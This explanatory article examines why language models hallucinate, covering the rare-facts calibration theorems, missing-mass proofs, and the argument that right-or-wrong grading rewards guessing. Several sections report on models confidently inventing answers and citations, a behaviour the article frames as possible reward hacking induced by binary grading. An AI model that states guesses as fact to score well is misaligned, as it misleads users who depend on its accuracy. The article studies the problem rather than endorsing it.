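# Why Language Models State Falsehoods: Rarely Seen Facts in Pretraining versus Grading That Rewards Guessing

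## Two explanations of why language models state falsehoods

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word. A hallucination is a plausible falsehood that the model states as fact. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) begin *Why Language Models Hallucinate* with an example about their lead author, Adam Tauman Kalai. They asked DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-source model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to reply with a day and month only if it knew. Over three attempts, the model answered "03-07", "15-06" and "01-01", all of which were wrong because Kalai's birthday is in the autumn.

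"I don't know" would have been an accurate reply every time. Researchers call declining to answer an abstention. Later models have failed in the same way. In November 2025, the same group asked ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek what "PGGB" stands for. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) reports three different expansions, all wrong, including "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth".

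Hallucination rates have dropped a good deal since the early chatbots, and some kinds of hallucination have nearly disappeared, but others remain. The newest models almost never cite academic sources that do not exist, according to UA.News' *Новые ИИ-модели почти перестали выдумывать ссылки*, a Russian-language summary of a Nature report from November 2026. The British fact-checking organisation Full Fact asked five chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks from mid-July 2026. The answers were usually right, according to the Turkish outlet TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, but the chatbots gave wrong answers in the same confident tone as right ones. On 15 September, DeepSeek still named Keir Starmer as prime minister, although Andy Burnham had taken office in July.

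Two of the explanations that researchers have proposed are statistical and place the problem at different stages of a model's training. One is that the training text mentions some facts too rarely, and the other is that tests reward a guess over an abstention.

### How developers train a model

In pretraining, developers feed a model a huge body of text, and an algorithm adjusts the model to give more probability to the words that come next in that text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, reports that this stage involves billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months of computing. The result is a base model, which continues the text it is given. Given the opening of an obituary, it will write more of the obituary and probably include a date of birth, because obituaries contain them.

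Post-training is all the training that follows pretraining. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model to imitate example answers. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and an algorithm makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The score may come from people's preferences between answers or, for mathematics and code, from an automatic check of whether the result is right. Several of these methods reduce hallucination, and they work well against the conspiracy theories and common misconceptions that a base model picks up from its training text.

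Calibration is the agreement between the probabilities someone assigns to events and how often those events happen. Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, borrow the standard illustration from the statistician A. P. Dawid. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she announces a 30% chance of rain, and her other figures match in the same way. Calibrated forecasts aren't necessarily very useful. A forecaster who announces the yearly average chance of rain every morning is calibrated too, but her forecasts don't help anyone tell which days are more likely to be dry.

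Pretraining tends to produce calibrated models. A model that consistently gave some class of statements too much probability could improve its predictions just by scaling that probability down, and pretraining adjusts the model to make such improvements. Consistent with this, OpenAI found that the GPT-4 base model's probabilities matched its success rate well on multiple-choice questions, and that the match was worse after reinforcement learning.

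### Facts too rare to learn

Kalai and Vempala argue that, for some facts, calibration makes a language model more likely to state falsehoods. They imagine a post reporting that Alexa Wilkins ate a tuna sandwich at a certain restaurant last Tuesday. A phone keyboard that suggests "sandwich" after "tuna" is predicting well. But if a program uses the same probabilities to write whole posts, nearly all the lunches it describes will be made up.

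A person's birthday and what they had for lunch are arbitrary facts. Nobody can infer them from other facts, so a model must have seen them, whereas it can do sums by learning the rules of arithmetic. A calibrated base model has learned what statements about birthdays look like and how often they occur, but if a person's birthday never came up in training, it has no reason to prefer one date to another. It therefore spreads its probability over many dates, nearly all of which are false.

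Kalai and Vempala proved that, under some conditions on the facts, a calibrated model's hallucination rate cannot fall much below the singleton rate, which is the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once. Statisticians use this rate to estimate how much a sample has missed. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear only once, a base model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. The bound holds even when the training text contains no errors. For national capitals, which appear many times, the bound is near zero, and models rarely get them wrong.

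Kalai and Vempala say explicitly that hallucination is not inevitable, although the title of their paper could suggest otherwise, because post-training can reduce it while making the model somewhat less calibrated. Kalai and colleagues later gave a simple example of a program that would never hallucinate. It has a table of stored answers and a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else. But it would be bad at predicting ordinary text, which is what pretraining trains models to do.

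The original proof left out prompts and abstentions. Kalai and Vempala, joined by Ofir Nachum and Edwin Zhang, added both in the 2025 paper. They also derived the result from a broader bound, which relates a model's rate of false output to the same model's error rate at sorting valid statements from invalid ones.

### Grading that rewards guessing

If post-training can remove these errors, something has to explain why so many remain. The four authors attributed them to grading, first in the same 2025 preprint and then, in revised form, in Nature in April 2026. Most of the tests developers use to judge models have binary grading, which gives 1 to a correct answer and 0 to both a wrong answer and an abstention, so abstaining can never score higher than guessing. OpenAI's plain-language summary, *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), gives the example of a model asked for someone's birthday.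 Guessing 10 September gives it a 1 in 365 chance of scoring, and abstaining gives it none. Students face the same incentive in exams that don't deduct marks for wrong answers, but the authors add that models, unlike students, are rarely evaluated in any other way.

The summary also gives figures for SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. OpenAI's older o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and abstained on 1%. Its newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 52%. A leaderboard that ranks by accuracy alone puts o4-mini first, even though it made nearly three times as many errors.

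Publishing an evaluation score does not change the model, and OpenAI grants that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". Kalai and colleagues argue in Nature that developers optimise for these scores when selecting data, architectures and algorithms, so a method that reduces errors but also lowers accuracy has trouble getting adopted. Binary grading can also affect models more directly, when developers use it as the reward in reinforcement learning. Evidence for one of these routes is not necessarily evidence for the other. As a remedy, Kalai and colleagues propose the open rubric, a question that states how errors and abstentions will be scored.

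Many false statements have other causes. Models repeat errors from their training text. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", which Kalai and colleagues attribute partly to models processing text in chunks of several letters. A chatbot that names last year's prime minister may be giving an answer that was once correct.

### Dividing the error rate in two

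The same people hold both explanations, so the open dispute is over how much of the error users see comes from facts the model never learned and how much comes from the model answering anyway. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, points out that Kalai and his co-authors name both causes but do not separate them empirically.

A little bookkeeping makes the dispute more exact. Call the share of questions that a model gets wrong when it must answer every one its knowledge gap. Then let the model abstain, and call the share of questions in the gap that it answers all the same its attempt rate. The error rate, meaning wrong answers as a share of all questions, is the product of the two:

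error rate = knowledge gap × attempt rate

Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong when it has to answer all of them, so its knowledge gap is 40%. When allowed to abstain, it declines 10 of those 40 and answers the other 30 wrongly. Its attempt rate is 30 out of 40, or 75%, and its error rate is 30%. The equation is true by definition as long as the model gives the same answers in both conditions. The model may also abstain on some of the 60 questions it would have got right, which lowers its accuracy but doesn't change its error rate.

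Developers could cut the 30 errors to 15 in two ways. They could halve the gap, for example with more training data or a larger model, and leave the attempt rate at 75%. Or they could leave the gap at 40 questions and get the model to abstain on 25 of them. The rare-facts explanation mainly concerns the gap, and the grading explanation mainly concerns the attempt rate.

The two explanations don't divide neatly into missing knowledge and guessing. Kalai and Vempala's bound is on false statements, not missing knowledge. It applies because a calibrated base model writes birthdays about as often as its training text does, so the theorem also partly accounts for base models' attempts to state facts they lack. Grading also affects how much a model knows, because an accuracy test rewards it for learning more facts as well as for guessing at the ones it lacks.

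In *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test built from a database of linked facts, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each described 38.80% of the subjects correctly. Llama hallucinated on 30.00% and Gemma on 58.67%, because Llama abstained far more often. If each model would have failed on every subject it declined to describe, both have a gap of 61.2%, and their attempt rates are about 49% for Llama and 96% for Gemma. But Llama may have abstained on some subjects it would have described correctly, in which case its true gap is smaller and its attempt rate higher. Only a test that makes the model answer every question can show whether this happened.

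Published figures also need care because "hallucination rate" has no fixed meaning. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) defines it as wrong answers divided by all questions, which is the error rate used here. For *AA-Omniscience*, a test from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) divide wrong answers by the questions the model did not get right, which comes close to the attempt rate. On their test, OpenAI's GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting had an accuracy of 39% and a hallucination rate of 81%. This means that the model answered about 49% of all the questions wrongly (81% of the 61% it did not get right), not that four in five of its answers were false.

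### Raising hallucination, or keeping it from falling

Discussions of the grading argument often conflate two claims. The stronger claim is that post-training under binary grading makes a model hallucinate more than its base model did. The weaker claim is that binary grading keeps hallucination from falling as far as it otherwise would. Suppose a base model gives 36 wrong answers to 100 questions, and the finished model gives 30. The stronger claim is then false for this model, but the weaker one may still be true, if the same post-training with some credit for abstaining would have reduced the number to 10.

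Kalai and his co-authors mostly defend the weaker claim, that hallucinations "persist" after post-training, and they accept that post-training has reduced them. They go further at one point in the 2025 preprint, where they allow that current methods may make some hallucinations worse. A critic who shows that finished models state fewer falsehoods than base models has therefore answered that remark but not the main argument.

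Some evidence supports the stronger claim, but it does not single out grading as the cause. Naboulsi compared open-weight models at successive stages of training, using questions about court cases and about scientific and medical papers. The rate of invented citations rose from 4.8% before post-training to 56.7% after it. Naboulsi does not claim to have shown that reward caused the rise, because the study never varied the reward and a model that has learned to follow instructions might also supply a citation whenever someone asks for one.

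The two claims therefore require different comparisons. Researchers can tell whether hallucination rose by measuring a model before and after post-training. To tell whether grading kept hallucination from falling, they have to post-train the same base model at least twice, changing only the score for abstaining.

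## The proof that calibrated models err on facts seen once

The rare-facts explanation rests on a theorem, which anyone can check without access to a company's model or training data. The theorem relies mainly on a method for estimating how much a sample has missed. The statistician I. J. Good published this method in 1953, having got the idea from Alan Turing. Kalai and Vempala applied it to the facts in a model's training text.

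### Estimating what a sample has missed

Suppose we have ten newspaper notices, each giving one person's birthday. Four are about Ana, two are about Ben, and Cleo, Dev, Eli and Fay have one each. The missing mass is the probability that the next notice will be about someone who isn't in these ten. We can't calculate it directly from the ten notices, because it depends on how often newspapers write about people these notices don't mention.

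But we can estimate the missing mass by taking out one notice at a time and treating it as the next to arrive. If the notice is one of Ana's or Ben's, the other nine still mention that person, so it brings nobody new. If it is Cleo's, none of the other nine mentions her, so she counts as new. Four of the ten notices bring somebody new in this way, so the estimate is 4/10, or 0.40. This equals the singleton rate, because a notice brings somebody new only if that person appears exactly once in the ten.

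The method works because each notice is an independent draw from the same newspapers, so the one taken out is no different from a fresh one. It is slightly off, since it measures what nine notices miss and not what ten miss. If person i accounts for a share pᵢ of all notices, then over many samples of size N:

average singleton rate = Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)^(N−1)

average missing mass = Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)^N

These averages differ by at most 1/N. The singleton rate also varies by chance from sample to sample, but replacing one notice changes it by at most 2/N, so this variation is small in a large sample. In the supplement to their Nature paper, Kalai and colleagues combine the two sources of error into one bound. With probability at least 1 − γ, the singleton rate is within 1/N + 2.42√(ln(4/γ)/N) of the missing mass. For ten notices the bound exceeds 1, so it rules nothing out. For a million notices and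 99% confidence, the gap is at most about 0.006.

Cleo's birthday is in the collection, so a reader with a good enough memory could remember it after seeing it once. Her notice is evidence that the newspapers also print notices about similar people whom the collection missed. In the theorems below, too, the unavoidable errors are on facts the model never saw, and the theorems use the number of facts it saw once to estimate how many it never saw.

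Kalai and Vempala argue that even a training text the size of the web can have many singletons, because developers take care to remove duplicate pages and because documents such as minutes of public meetings contain many unremarkable facts that nobody repeats. They add that in many large collections, a constant fraction of the distinct items appear exactly once, however much the collection grows. That last point is weaker than it looks, because the theorem concerns the share of mentions, not the share of distinct items. In the example, four of the six people are singletons, but they account for only four of the ten notices.

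### Kalai and Vempala's theorem

The 2023 theorem assumes conditions that are deliberately favorable to the model. Each document contains at most one fact, all the text is true, and the documents are drawn independently from a source that never changes. The model writes without a prompt, so a misleading question can't cause errors. Kalai and Vempala expect real conditions to be harder, though they allow that some real-world features, such as documents with several facts, might lower the error rate.

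The proof makes two main assumptions about the facts. The first, "sparse facts", is that falsehoods far outnumber truths, with at most e^(−s) true statements for every false one, for some large s. The second, "regular facts", is that every statement absent from the training text is equally likely to be true, given that text. The simplest version of the theorem also assumes "regular probabilities", which means that all the absent statements have the same expected frequency in future text. Facts about what people ate for lunch roughly fit these assumptions, except when somebody eats the same thing in the same place every day, because a model could learn that pattern.

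The proof defines calibration by the meaning of statements. A model is calibrated if the statements to which it gives the same probability, say one in a million, each make up, on average, one in a million of the statements in the source of its training text. Kalai and Vempala avoid defining calibration word by word because trigram models, which predict each word from the two before it, are calibrated in that sense but produce mostly gibberish.

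With sr for the singleton rate, N for the number of documents and err for the model's hallucination rate, the theorem states that with probability at least 1 − γ:

err ≥ sr − miscalibration − 3e^(−s)/γ − √(6 ln(6/γ)/N)

The missing mass is the total frequency, in real text, of statements absent from the training data. A calibrated model must give these statements nearly the same total probability. It may assign the same probability to every statement in a large group, but unseen statements vastly outnumber seen ones, so this shifts little probability from the unseen to the seen. Few unseen statements are true, and the model has no way to identify them, so nearly all the probability it gives to unseen statements falls on falsehoods. The missing mass cannot be observed directly, so the proof uses the Good-Turing method to estimate it from the singleton rate, which can be counted in the training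 text.

The theorem applies separately to each type of fact. In Kalai and Vempala's hypothetical example, half of all posts about lunches occur exactly once, so a calibrated model would make up about half of the lunches it describes, however accurate it is on other subjects.

The subtracted terms matter more for some types of fact than for others. For article titles, plausible falsehoods are so numerous that 3e^(−s)/γ is negligible. But if there are only 364 falsehoods for each truth, as with birthdays, the term is 300/364, or 0.82, at 99% confidence, which more than cancels a singleton rate of 0.20. At 50% confidence, it is under 0.02. The term depends so heavily on the confidence level because the proof uses Markov's inequality, a crude bound based only on an average.

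Kalai and Vempala also show that, in general, calibration alone doesn't force a hallucination rate much above this lower bound. They construct a model that memorises every fact in its training text, though it would be useless as a language model. It gives the memorised facts a total probability of 1 − sr, spread evenly, and spreads the remaining sr evenly over everything it has not seen. With high probability this model is almost perfectly calibrated, and it hallucinates at a rate no higher than sr.

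The assumption of regular facts is the most open to challenge, because under it a model can almost never say something both new and true. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, point out that under the original assumptions no learning algorithm could make a discovery. They add a "frontier" of unseen statements that the training data make plausible but not certain, each with a probability of being true between α and β. On that frontier, the expected ratio of discoveries to hallucinations lies between α/(1 − α) and β/(1 − β). If every frontier statement is as likely to be true as false, the model makes one discovery per hallucination on average. A calibrated model with a singleton rate of 0.20 whose unseen statements all came from such a frontier would then hallucinate at a rate of about 0.10, half of what the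 original theorem requires. The 2023 bound is therefore too high for facts that a model can partly infer, and most reliable for facts that it cannot, such as birthdays.

### Proving that errors exist and proving how many

The theorem implies that a calibrated model will hallucinate, and at about what rate. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, separate these two claims and find that the first requires a much weaker condition than calibration. In their terms, a model innovates if it gives any probability to statements absent from its training text. Since that text contains only truths, a model can't hallucinate without innovating.

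Conversely, a model that innovates almost certainly hallucinates. Let K be the largest number of facts the world can contain and |U| the number of unseen statements. A model that innovates can produce at least one unseen statement, and under regular facts that statement is true with probability at most K/|U|. So the model hallucinates, at some rate above zero, with probability at least 1 − K/|U|. With 364 falsehoods for each fact, that is more than 99.7%. A calibrated model innovates whenever the missing mass is above zero, but so do many uncalibrated ones. Giving up calibration is therefore not enough to prevent hallucination in this framework, because the model must also never produce a statement it hasn't seen.

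The existence result would hold even if the model hallucinated only once in a trillion statements. Das and Srivastava also prove a lower bound on the rate. With probability at least 1 − γ, the hallucination rate is at least the innovation rate times 1 − K/(γ|U|). With 364 falsehoods for each fact and 95% confidence, a model that gives 20% of its probability to unseen statements must hallucinate at least about 19% of the time. A second bound holds with higher confidence but guarantees only the innovation rate divided by K + 1. Its proof shows that a model that spreads its probability over many unseen statements hits mostly falsehoods, because truths are sparse, while one that concentrates it on a few has no way of choosing the true ones.

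They then convert these results into bounds based on the missing mass. Without the assumption of regular probabilities, Kalai and Vempala's bound has an error term that grows with the amount of training data, and it becomes empty once the number of documents exceeds roughly |U|/K. In the world with 364 falsehoods per fact, this happens after a few hundred documents. Someone might conclude that a large enough training text could end hallucination. The new bound removes the dependence on the amount of data:

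err ≥ (missing mass)/(K + 1) − 1/(γ|U|) − miscalibration

Dividing by K + 1 makes the bound much weaker. In a world with a million facts and a missing mass of 0.20, the guaranteed hallucination rate is below two in ten million. Das and Srivastava regard the result as recovering the earlier conclusion under weaker assumptions, but for practical purposes it is another proof that hallucination exists. Deriving a meaningful rate from the missing mass still requires the stronger assumptions.

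Das and Srivastava also trained small models on 2,350 customer reviews to predict each word from the one to six words before it. The innovation rate closely tracked the hallucination rate, whether a person or one of four language models judged the output. However, the judges decided whether a text could be a review, not whether it was true, so the result provides little evidence about factual errors.

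### Sorting valid statements from errors

Kalai, Vempala and two new co-authors arrive at the singleton rate another way, starting with a task called "Is it valid?", which is to label each statement valid or invalid. They divide all plausible statements into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors. Half the test items are valid statements, appearing as often as they do in the source of the training text, and half are errors picked uniformly at random from E.

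Any language model can serve as the sorter, because it gives every statement a probability. The rule is to label a statement valid if its probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors. If err_iiv is the share of test items that this rule mislabels, then Kalai and colleagues prove that for every language model:

err ≥ 2 err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The term |V|/|E| is the number of valid statements divided by the number of errors. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to all the statements above the threshold and the total of their true frequencies.

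Suppose, ignoring abstentions, that a model has never seen a particular person's birthday and gives each of the 365 possible dates a probability of 1/365. One date is valid and the other 364 are wrong. Each probability is below the threshold of 1/364, so the rule labels every date invalid. It misclassifies only the valid date, which makes up half of the test, so err_iiv is 1/2. No date is above the threshold, so δ is zero. The inequality then gives err ≥ 1 − 1/364, or 0.99725. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, or 0.99726.

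The proof treats statements above and below the threshold separately. Above it, the sorting mistakes are errors that the rule labels valid. Each such error makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model generates it with probability greater than 1/|E|. So above the threshold, the model's rate of generating errors is at least twice the rate of sorting mistakes.

Below the threshold, the mistakes are valid statements that the rule labels invalid. Only valid statements occur in the training distribution, and they make up half of the test, so twice the rate of these mistakes equals the total frequency of statements below the threshold in the training distribution. The model assigns this region the same total probability, to within δ. The region contains at most |V| valid statements, each with a probability of at most 1/|E|, so their total probability is at most |V|/|E|. The rest of the probability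 the model assigns to the region is on errors. Adding the results for the two regions gives the inequality.

The proof makes no use of how the model works, and it holds whether or not the model is calibrated. But it is informative only when δ is small. Pretraining should keep it small, since rescaling miscalibrated probabilities improves a model's predictions, and a short calculation confirms this for δ. Pretraining lowers a quantity called cross-entropy loss, the average of −log p̂(x) over texts x from the training distribution, where p̂(x) is the probability the model gives to x. Call the set of statements above the threshold A. Suppose we multiply the probability of everything in A by 1 + α and then rescale all the probabilities so that they sum to 1. Horokh and Rizzo (2026), in *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them*, their notes on a lecture that Kalai gave at MIT, work out the new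 loss:

loss(α) = loss(0) + log(1 + α p̂(A)) − p(A) log(1 + α)

Here p(A) is the true frequency of A. At α = 0 the slope of this curve is p̂(A) − p(A), which equals δ up to sign. So unless δ is zero, a small adjustment in one direction or the other lowers the loss. If the model gives A a probability of 0.9 when its true frequency is 0.8, multiplying A's probability by 4/9 and rescaling brings it to 0.8. This adjustment lowers the loss most.

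The argument assumes that the model can make such an adjustment and that training continues until no small change lowers the loss. It also uses the loss over the full distribution of text, whereas developers train on a finite sample. A model that only repeated its training text could do very well on that sample and would never err if the text was true. But its δ would equal the missing mass, because it gives no probability to anything the sample missed. Kalai and colleagues exclude such a model because it fails at the basic goal of pretraining, which is to match the distribution of language.

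A model that gives every statement the same probability has a δ of zero, like the forecaster who always announces the yearly average. The argument requires the totals to match at only one threshold, whereas the usual measures require calibration at every level of probability. Someone who knew |E| could check the match by comparing how often the model gives training text and its own output a probability above that threshold.

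### The theorem for arbitrary facts

To get from sorting to the singleton rate, Kalai and colleagues describe a world of arbitrary facts. Each prompt, such as a question about someone's birthday, has a fixed set of possible answers, and one is chosen at random as the correct answer, independently for each prompt. The training text gives the correct answer to a prompt with some probability and otherwise contains an abstention, which counts as valid. A prompt is a singleton if the training text gives its answer exactly once, and sr is the number of singletons divided by N, the number of training examples.

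The main step in the proof concerns prompts that the training text never answers. The training algorithm has no information about the correct answers to these prompts, so we can treat the answers as if they were picked at random after training. Suppose the sorting rule has labelled 100 of a person's 365 dates valid. The correct date is outside these 100 with probability 265/365, and the rule accepts on average 100/365 of the wrong dates. Correct and wrong dates each make up half of the test, so the expected error rate is half of 265/365 plus half of 100/365, which is 1/2. The result is the same for any number of accepted dates, so no sorting rule can be expected to do better than random guessing on unseen prompts.

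Doubling this rate, as the inequality requires, gives the missing mass, and the singleton rate estimates the missing mass. With E_c for the set of wrong answers to prompt c, the theorem states that with a probability of at least 99%:

err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

The 2 is there because each prompt has two valid responses, the correct answer and an abstention. The term with √N covers bad luck in the sample. Kalai and colleagues also describe an efficient algorithm that produces a perfectly calibrated model whose error rate, again with a probability of at least 99%, satisfies:

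err ≤ sr − sr/(max|E_c| + 1) + 13/√N

For birthdays, there are 364 wrong dates per person. Suppose that the singleton rate is 0.20 and the model is perfectly calibrated, so δ is zero. With a million training examples, 2/364 is 0.005 and the term with √N is 0.118. Subtracting both from 0.20 gives a lower bound of about 0.08 on the error rate.

| Training examples | Floor for any calibrated model | Ceiling for the constructed model |
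|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | none | 0.33 |
| 1 million | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| 100 million | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| 10 billion | 0.19 | 0.20 |

The floor rises above zero only at about 330,000 examples. The paper's summary of the theorem is that a singleton rate of 20% means hallucinating on at least 20% of birthday facts. This is therefore a fair approximation for very large training texts but not for small ones. With 364 wrong dates, the floor stays slightly below 0.20 however much text there is. The result is still a large improvement on the 2023 theorem, which guarantees nothing for these birthdays at the same level of confidence. The improvement comes from assuming that the answers are independent, which allows a tighter bound than Markov's inequality gives.

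The ceiling describes one constructed model and is not a prediction for real ones. The constructed model retains every date that appears even once in its training data. A model that retained no dates and picked them at random would also be calibrated, and it would be wrong 364 times out of 365.

### Why models invent references

Invented references to books and articles were among the most notorious hallucinations of early chatbots, but Kalai and Vempala acknowledge that their proof does not easily explain them. They reason that publishing is a form of advertising, so even a paper that nobody cites usually appears on its author's CV, on a university website and in several indexes. Apart from very recent papers, few references should therefore appear only once in the training data, and the proof's lower bound on how often a model invents them should be close to zero.

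This doesn't contradict the theorem, because a model can always do worse than a lower bound. But if the authors are right about how often references are repeated, the singleton rate explains little about one of the best-known kinds of hallucination. They attribute it to what they call poor models, meaning that either no model of a given kind can represent the facts well, or a better one exists and training has not found it.

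The sorting inequality covers this cause too. If even the best sorter of a given kind mislabels many items, every model of that kind must generate many errors. Kalai and colleagues illustrate this with trigram models and two prompts, "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of". The valid endings are "her mind" and "his mind". A trigram model uses only the last two words, "out of", so it predicts the same endings for both prompts. At least half of its endings must be wrong, however often both sentences occur in the training text. Changing the model can remove an error of this type. DeepSeek-V3 miscounts the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", but DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, reliably counts them by spelling the word first.

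A large neural network doesn't have a trigram model's limitations, so when it gets references wrong, the more likely problem is memory. Kalai and Vempala suggest that even a model with far more parameters than there are articles may lack room for all their titles, because the same parameters must store much else. In *The Cost of Compression*, Wang, Xu and Guo (2026) prove a bound that adds the error from storing seen facts imperfectly to the error from guessing at unseen ones. If each fact has ten equally likely answers, perfect recall takes about 3.3 bits per fact, so a memory of 160 bits can hold 48 facts. A model that has seen more facts than that and must store them all will get some wrong. When Wang, Xu and Guo trained Qwen3-8B on invented facts, keeping the number of adjustable parameters fixed, its errors on those facts rose as the number of facts increased.

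*Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (Guo and Li, 2026) explains why a model that runs out of memory may hallucinate instead of abstaining. It considers a system that must recognise a set of true statements among a vastly larger number of plausible ones, using as little memory as possible. Even with perfect data, the most memory-efficient solution under the usual logarithmic loss is to accept all the true statements and some false ones with the same high confidence. According to the paper's formula, accepting 1% of the false statements requires about 6.6 bits per fact, and each further halving of that share requires one more bit. There are so many plausible but non-existent references that even a small share of them is a large number.

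In the missing-mass argument, Kalai and Vempala's models err because calibration makes them give probability to facts they never saw. Guo and Li's system errs even though they assume it has seen every true fact or may treat the rest as false. Their theorem is about recognising statements, so a model that writes references might do better or worse.

Studies of bibliographic references suggest that a model needs to see a reference many times before it can reproduce it. *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation* (2025) reports that GPT-4.1's accuracy on computer science papers rose strongly with the number of citations, and that the model reproduced references almost word for word for papers with more than about 1,000 citations. The instructions effectively ruled out abstaining, so the study measured the model's recall more than its tendency to guess. Niimi (2025), in *Hierarchical Memorization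 in Large Language Models*, found a turning point at around 90 citations and near-perfect recall from about 1,200. The model learned titles and first authors earliest and hardly learned publication years at all. It also sometimes confused well-cited papers that had similar titles and authors.

If a model needs dozens of repetitions to learn a reference, a low singleton rate offers little protection, and Kalai and Vempala are right to look for a cause in the model. But citation counts only approximate how often a reference appears in the training text. If that text left out most of the journals citing a paper, it might contain the reference only once or twice, so rare exposure may explain more of these errors than they suppose. The results in *GhostCite* (2026) fit both explanations. The share of generated references that were fabricated rose from 27.61% for those dated 2000 to 98.75% for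 those dated 2025. Recent papers have had less time to accumulate mentions, and some appeared after the models' training data ended.

Kalai and Vempala predicted that developers might be able to fix invented references without post-training, by changing the model or how it learns. UA.News reported that such references have nearly disappeared from the newest models, which fits this prediction but doesn't show which change removed them.

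### Models that escape the bound

The theorem for arbitrary facts concerns the average error rate when prompts are as frequent as they are in the training text. A different mix of prompts can raise or lower that rate. Users who asked only about the birthdays of heads of state would see fewer errors than the singleton rate suggests, and users researching their own family trees would see more. Kalai and colleagues call it unrealistic to assume the same frequencies, but they expect a different mix to produce even more errors and overlook cases where it would produce fewer.

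Allowing abstentions doesn't remove the lower bound on errors either, even though the theorem counts abstentions as valid. Suppose the training text answers nine in ten questions about birthdays and says "I don't know" to the rest. When asked about a person who doesn't appear in that text, the calibrated model in the upper bound abstains one time in ten and otherwise picks a date at random. The abstentions in the text reflect what its writers didn't know, which is unrelated to which facts the model lacks. This is why the authors reject the idea that cleaning up the training text and adding abstentions would solve most of the problem.

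A model that always abstains never hallucinates, which is consistent with the bound because the model is badly calibrated. If one in ten answers in its training text is an abstention, the model gives abstentions a probability of 1 when their true frequency is 0.1. Its δ is therefore 0.9, which makes the bound negative. In Horokh and Rizzo's version of this example, abstentions are so rare in the training text that δ is close to 1. They contrast this model with one whose probabilities exactly match those of the text's source. That model never errs and has a δ of zero, but training it would take a prohibitive amount of text.

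A model can avoid errors without abstaining on every question. If it answers the birthday questions it has seen exactly as its training text does and abstains on the rest, it makes no errors. Its miscalibration δ equals the missing mass, so with a singleton rate of 0.20, δ would be only about 0.20. Pretraining penalizes such a model because, whenever a new birthday appears in the text, the model has given the correct date almost no probability, which makes the cross-entropy loss very high. Post-training doesn't have to use that loss, and the theorem sets no minimum error rate for a model this miscalibrated.

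## The argument that right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Post-training could therefore teach a model to abstain when asked about birthdays it never saw. Kalai and colleagues argue that this happens too rarely because most of the tests developers care about use binary grading, which gives an abstention no more credit than a wrong answer. The mathematical part of the argument is easy to prove. The evidence is much weaker for the rest, which concerns how test scores influence the way developers build models.

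### Why abstaining never scores best

Kalai and colleagues call the mathematical part of the argument Observation 1. They imagine a test-taker who knows the question, the plausible responses and which of these count as abstentions, but not which response is correct. A binary grader scores each response 0 or 1, giving 0 to every abstention and 1 to at least one other response. The test-taker's belief about the answer key may range from near certainty to complete ignorance.

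Under such a grader, an answer's expected score is the probability that it is correct, and the expected score of abstaining is zero. Every possible answer key contains at least one correct answer, so the probabilities of all the answers add up to at least 1. Since there are finitely many answers, at least one has a probability above zero, and therefore a higher expected score than abstaining. This holds for any belief about the answer key, so abstaining is never the best response.

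The result also holds for a model that can search the web, because some searches find nothing, and guessing then still beats abstaining. But the result requires that some answer would earn the point. If a test asks for the birthday of an invented person and gives every response zero, guessing and abstaining tie. Observation 1 doesn't establish how much a guess gains, or whether training produces models that behave like score-maximising test-takers.

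### The arithmetic of penalties

A penalty for wrong answers changes the result. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses L points. A model whose answer has a probability p of being correct then earns, on average:

p − (1 − p)L

This is positive only if p is greater than L/(1 + L). So a tester who wants models to answer only when they are more than t confident should set the penalty L to t/(1 − t). For thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9, the penalties are 1, 3 and 9. The 2025 preprint by Kalai and colleagues gives the penalty for 0.75 as 2, which is a misprint, since a penalty of 2 corresponds to a threshold of two thirds.

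| Confidence in the answer | Average score, no penalty | Penalty 1 | Penalty 3 | Penalty 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

A tester can set the same thresholds without negative marks by giving one point for a correct answer, none for an error, and t points for abstaining, where t is the threshold. If abstaining earns 0.75, answering raises the expected score only when the answer is more than 75% likely to be correct. Developers can also use these scores as a reward in training. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025), which does this, suggests an error penalty of 1 for homework help and 100 for medical diagnosis. The penalty of 100 corresponds to a threshold of 99%.

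The idea is much older than language models. Chow (1957) designed a character-recognition system by assigning weights to errors, rejections and correct recognitions. In 1970, Chow published a general analysis of the trade-off between errors and rejections, which Kalai and colleagues credit. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) restates Chow's rule with a penalty of 1 for an error and c for a rejection. The best policy is to reject, or decline to give a label, whenever the most likely label has a probability of 1 − c or less. Binary grading penalises an abstention as much as an error, so c is 1, and the rule is to abstain only if the best answer has no chance of being right.

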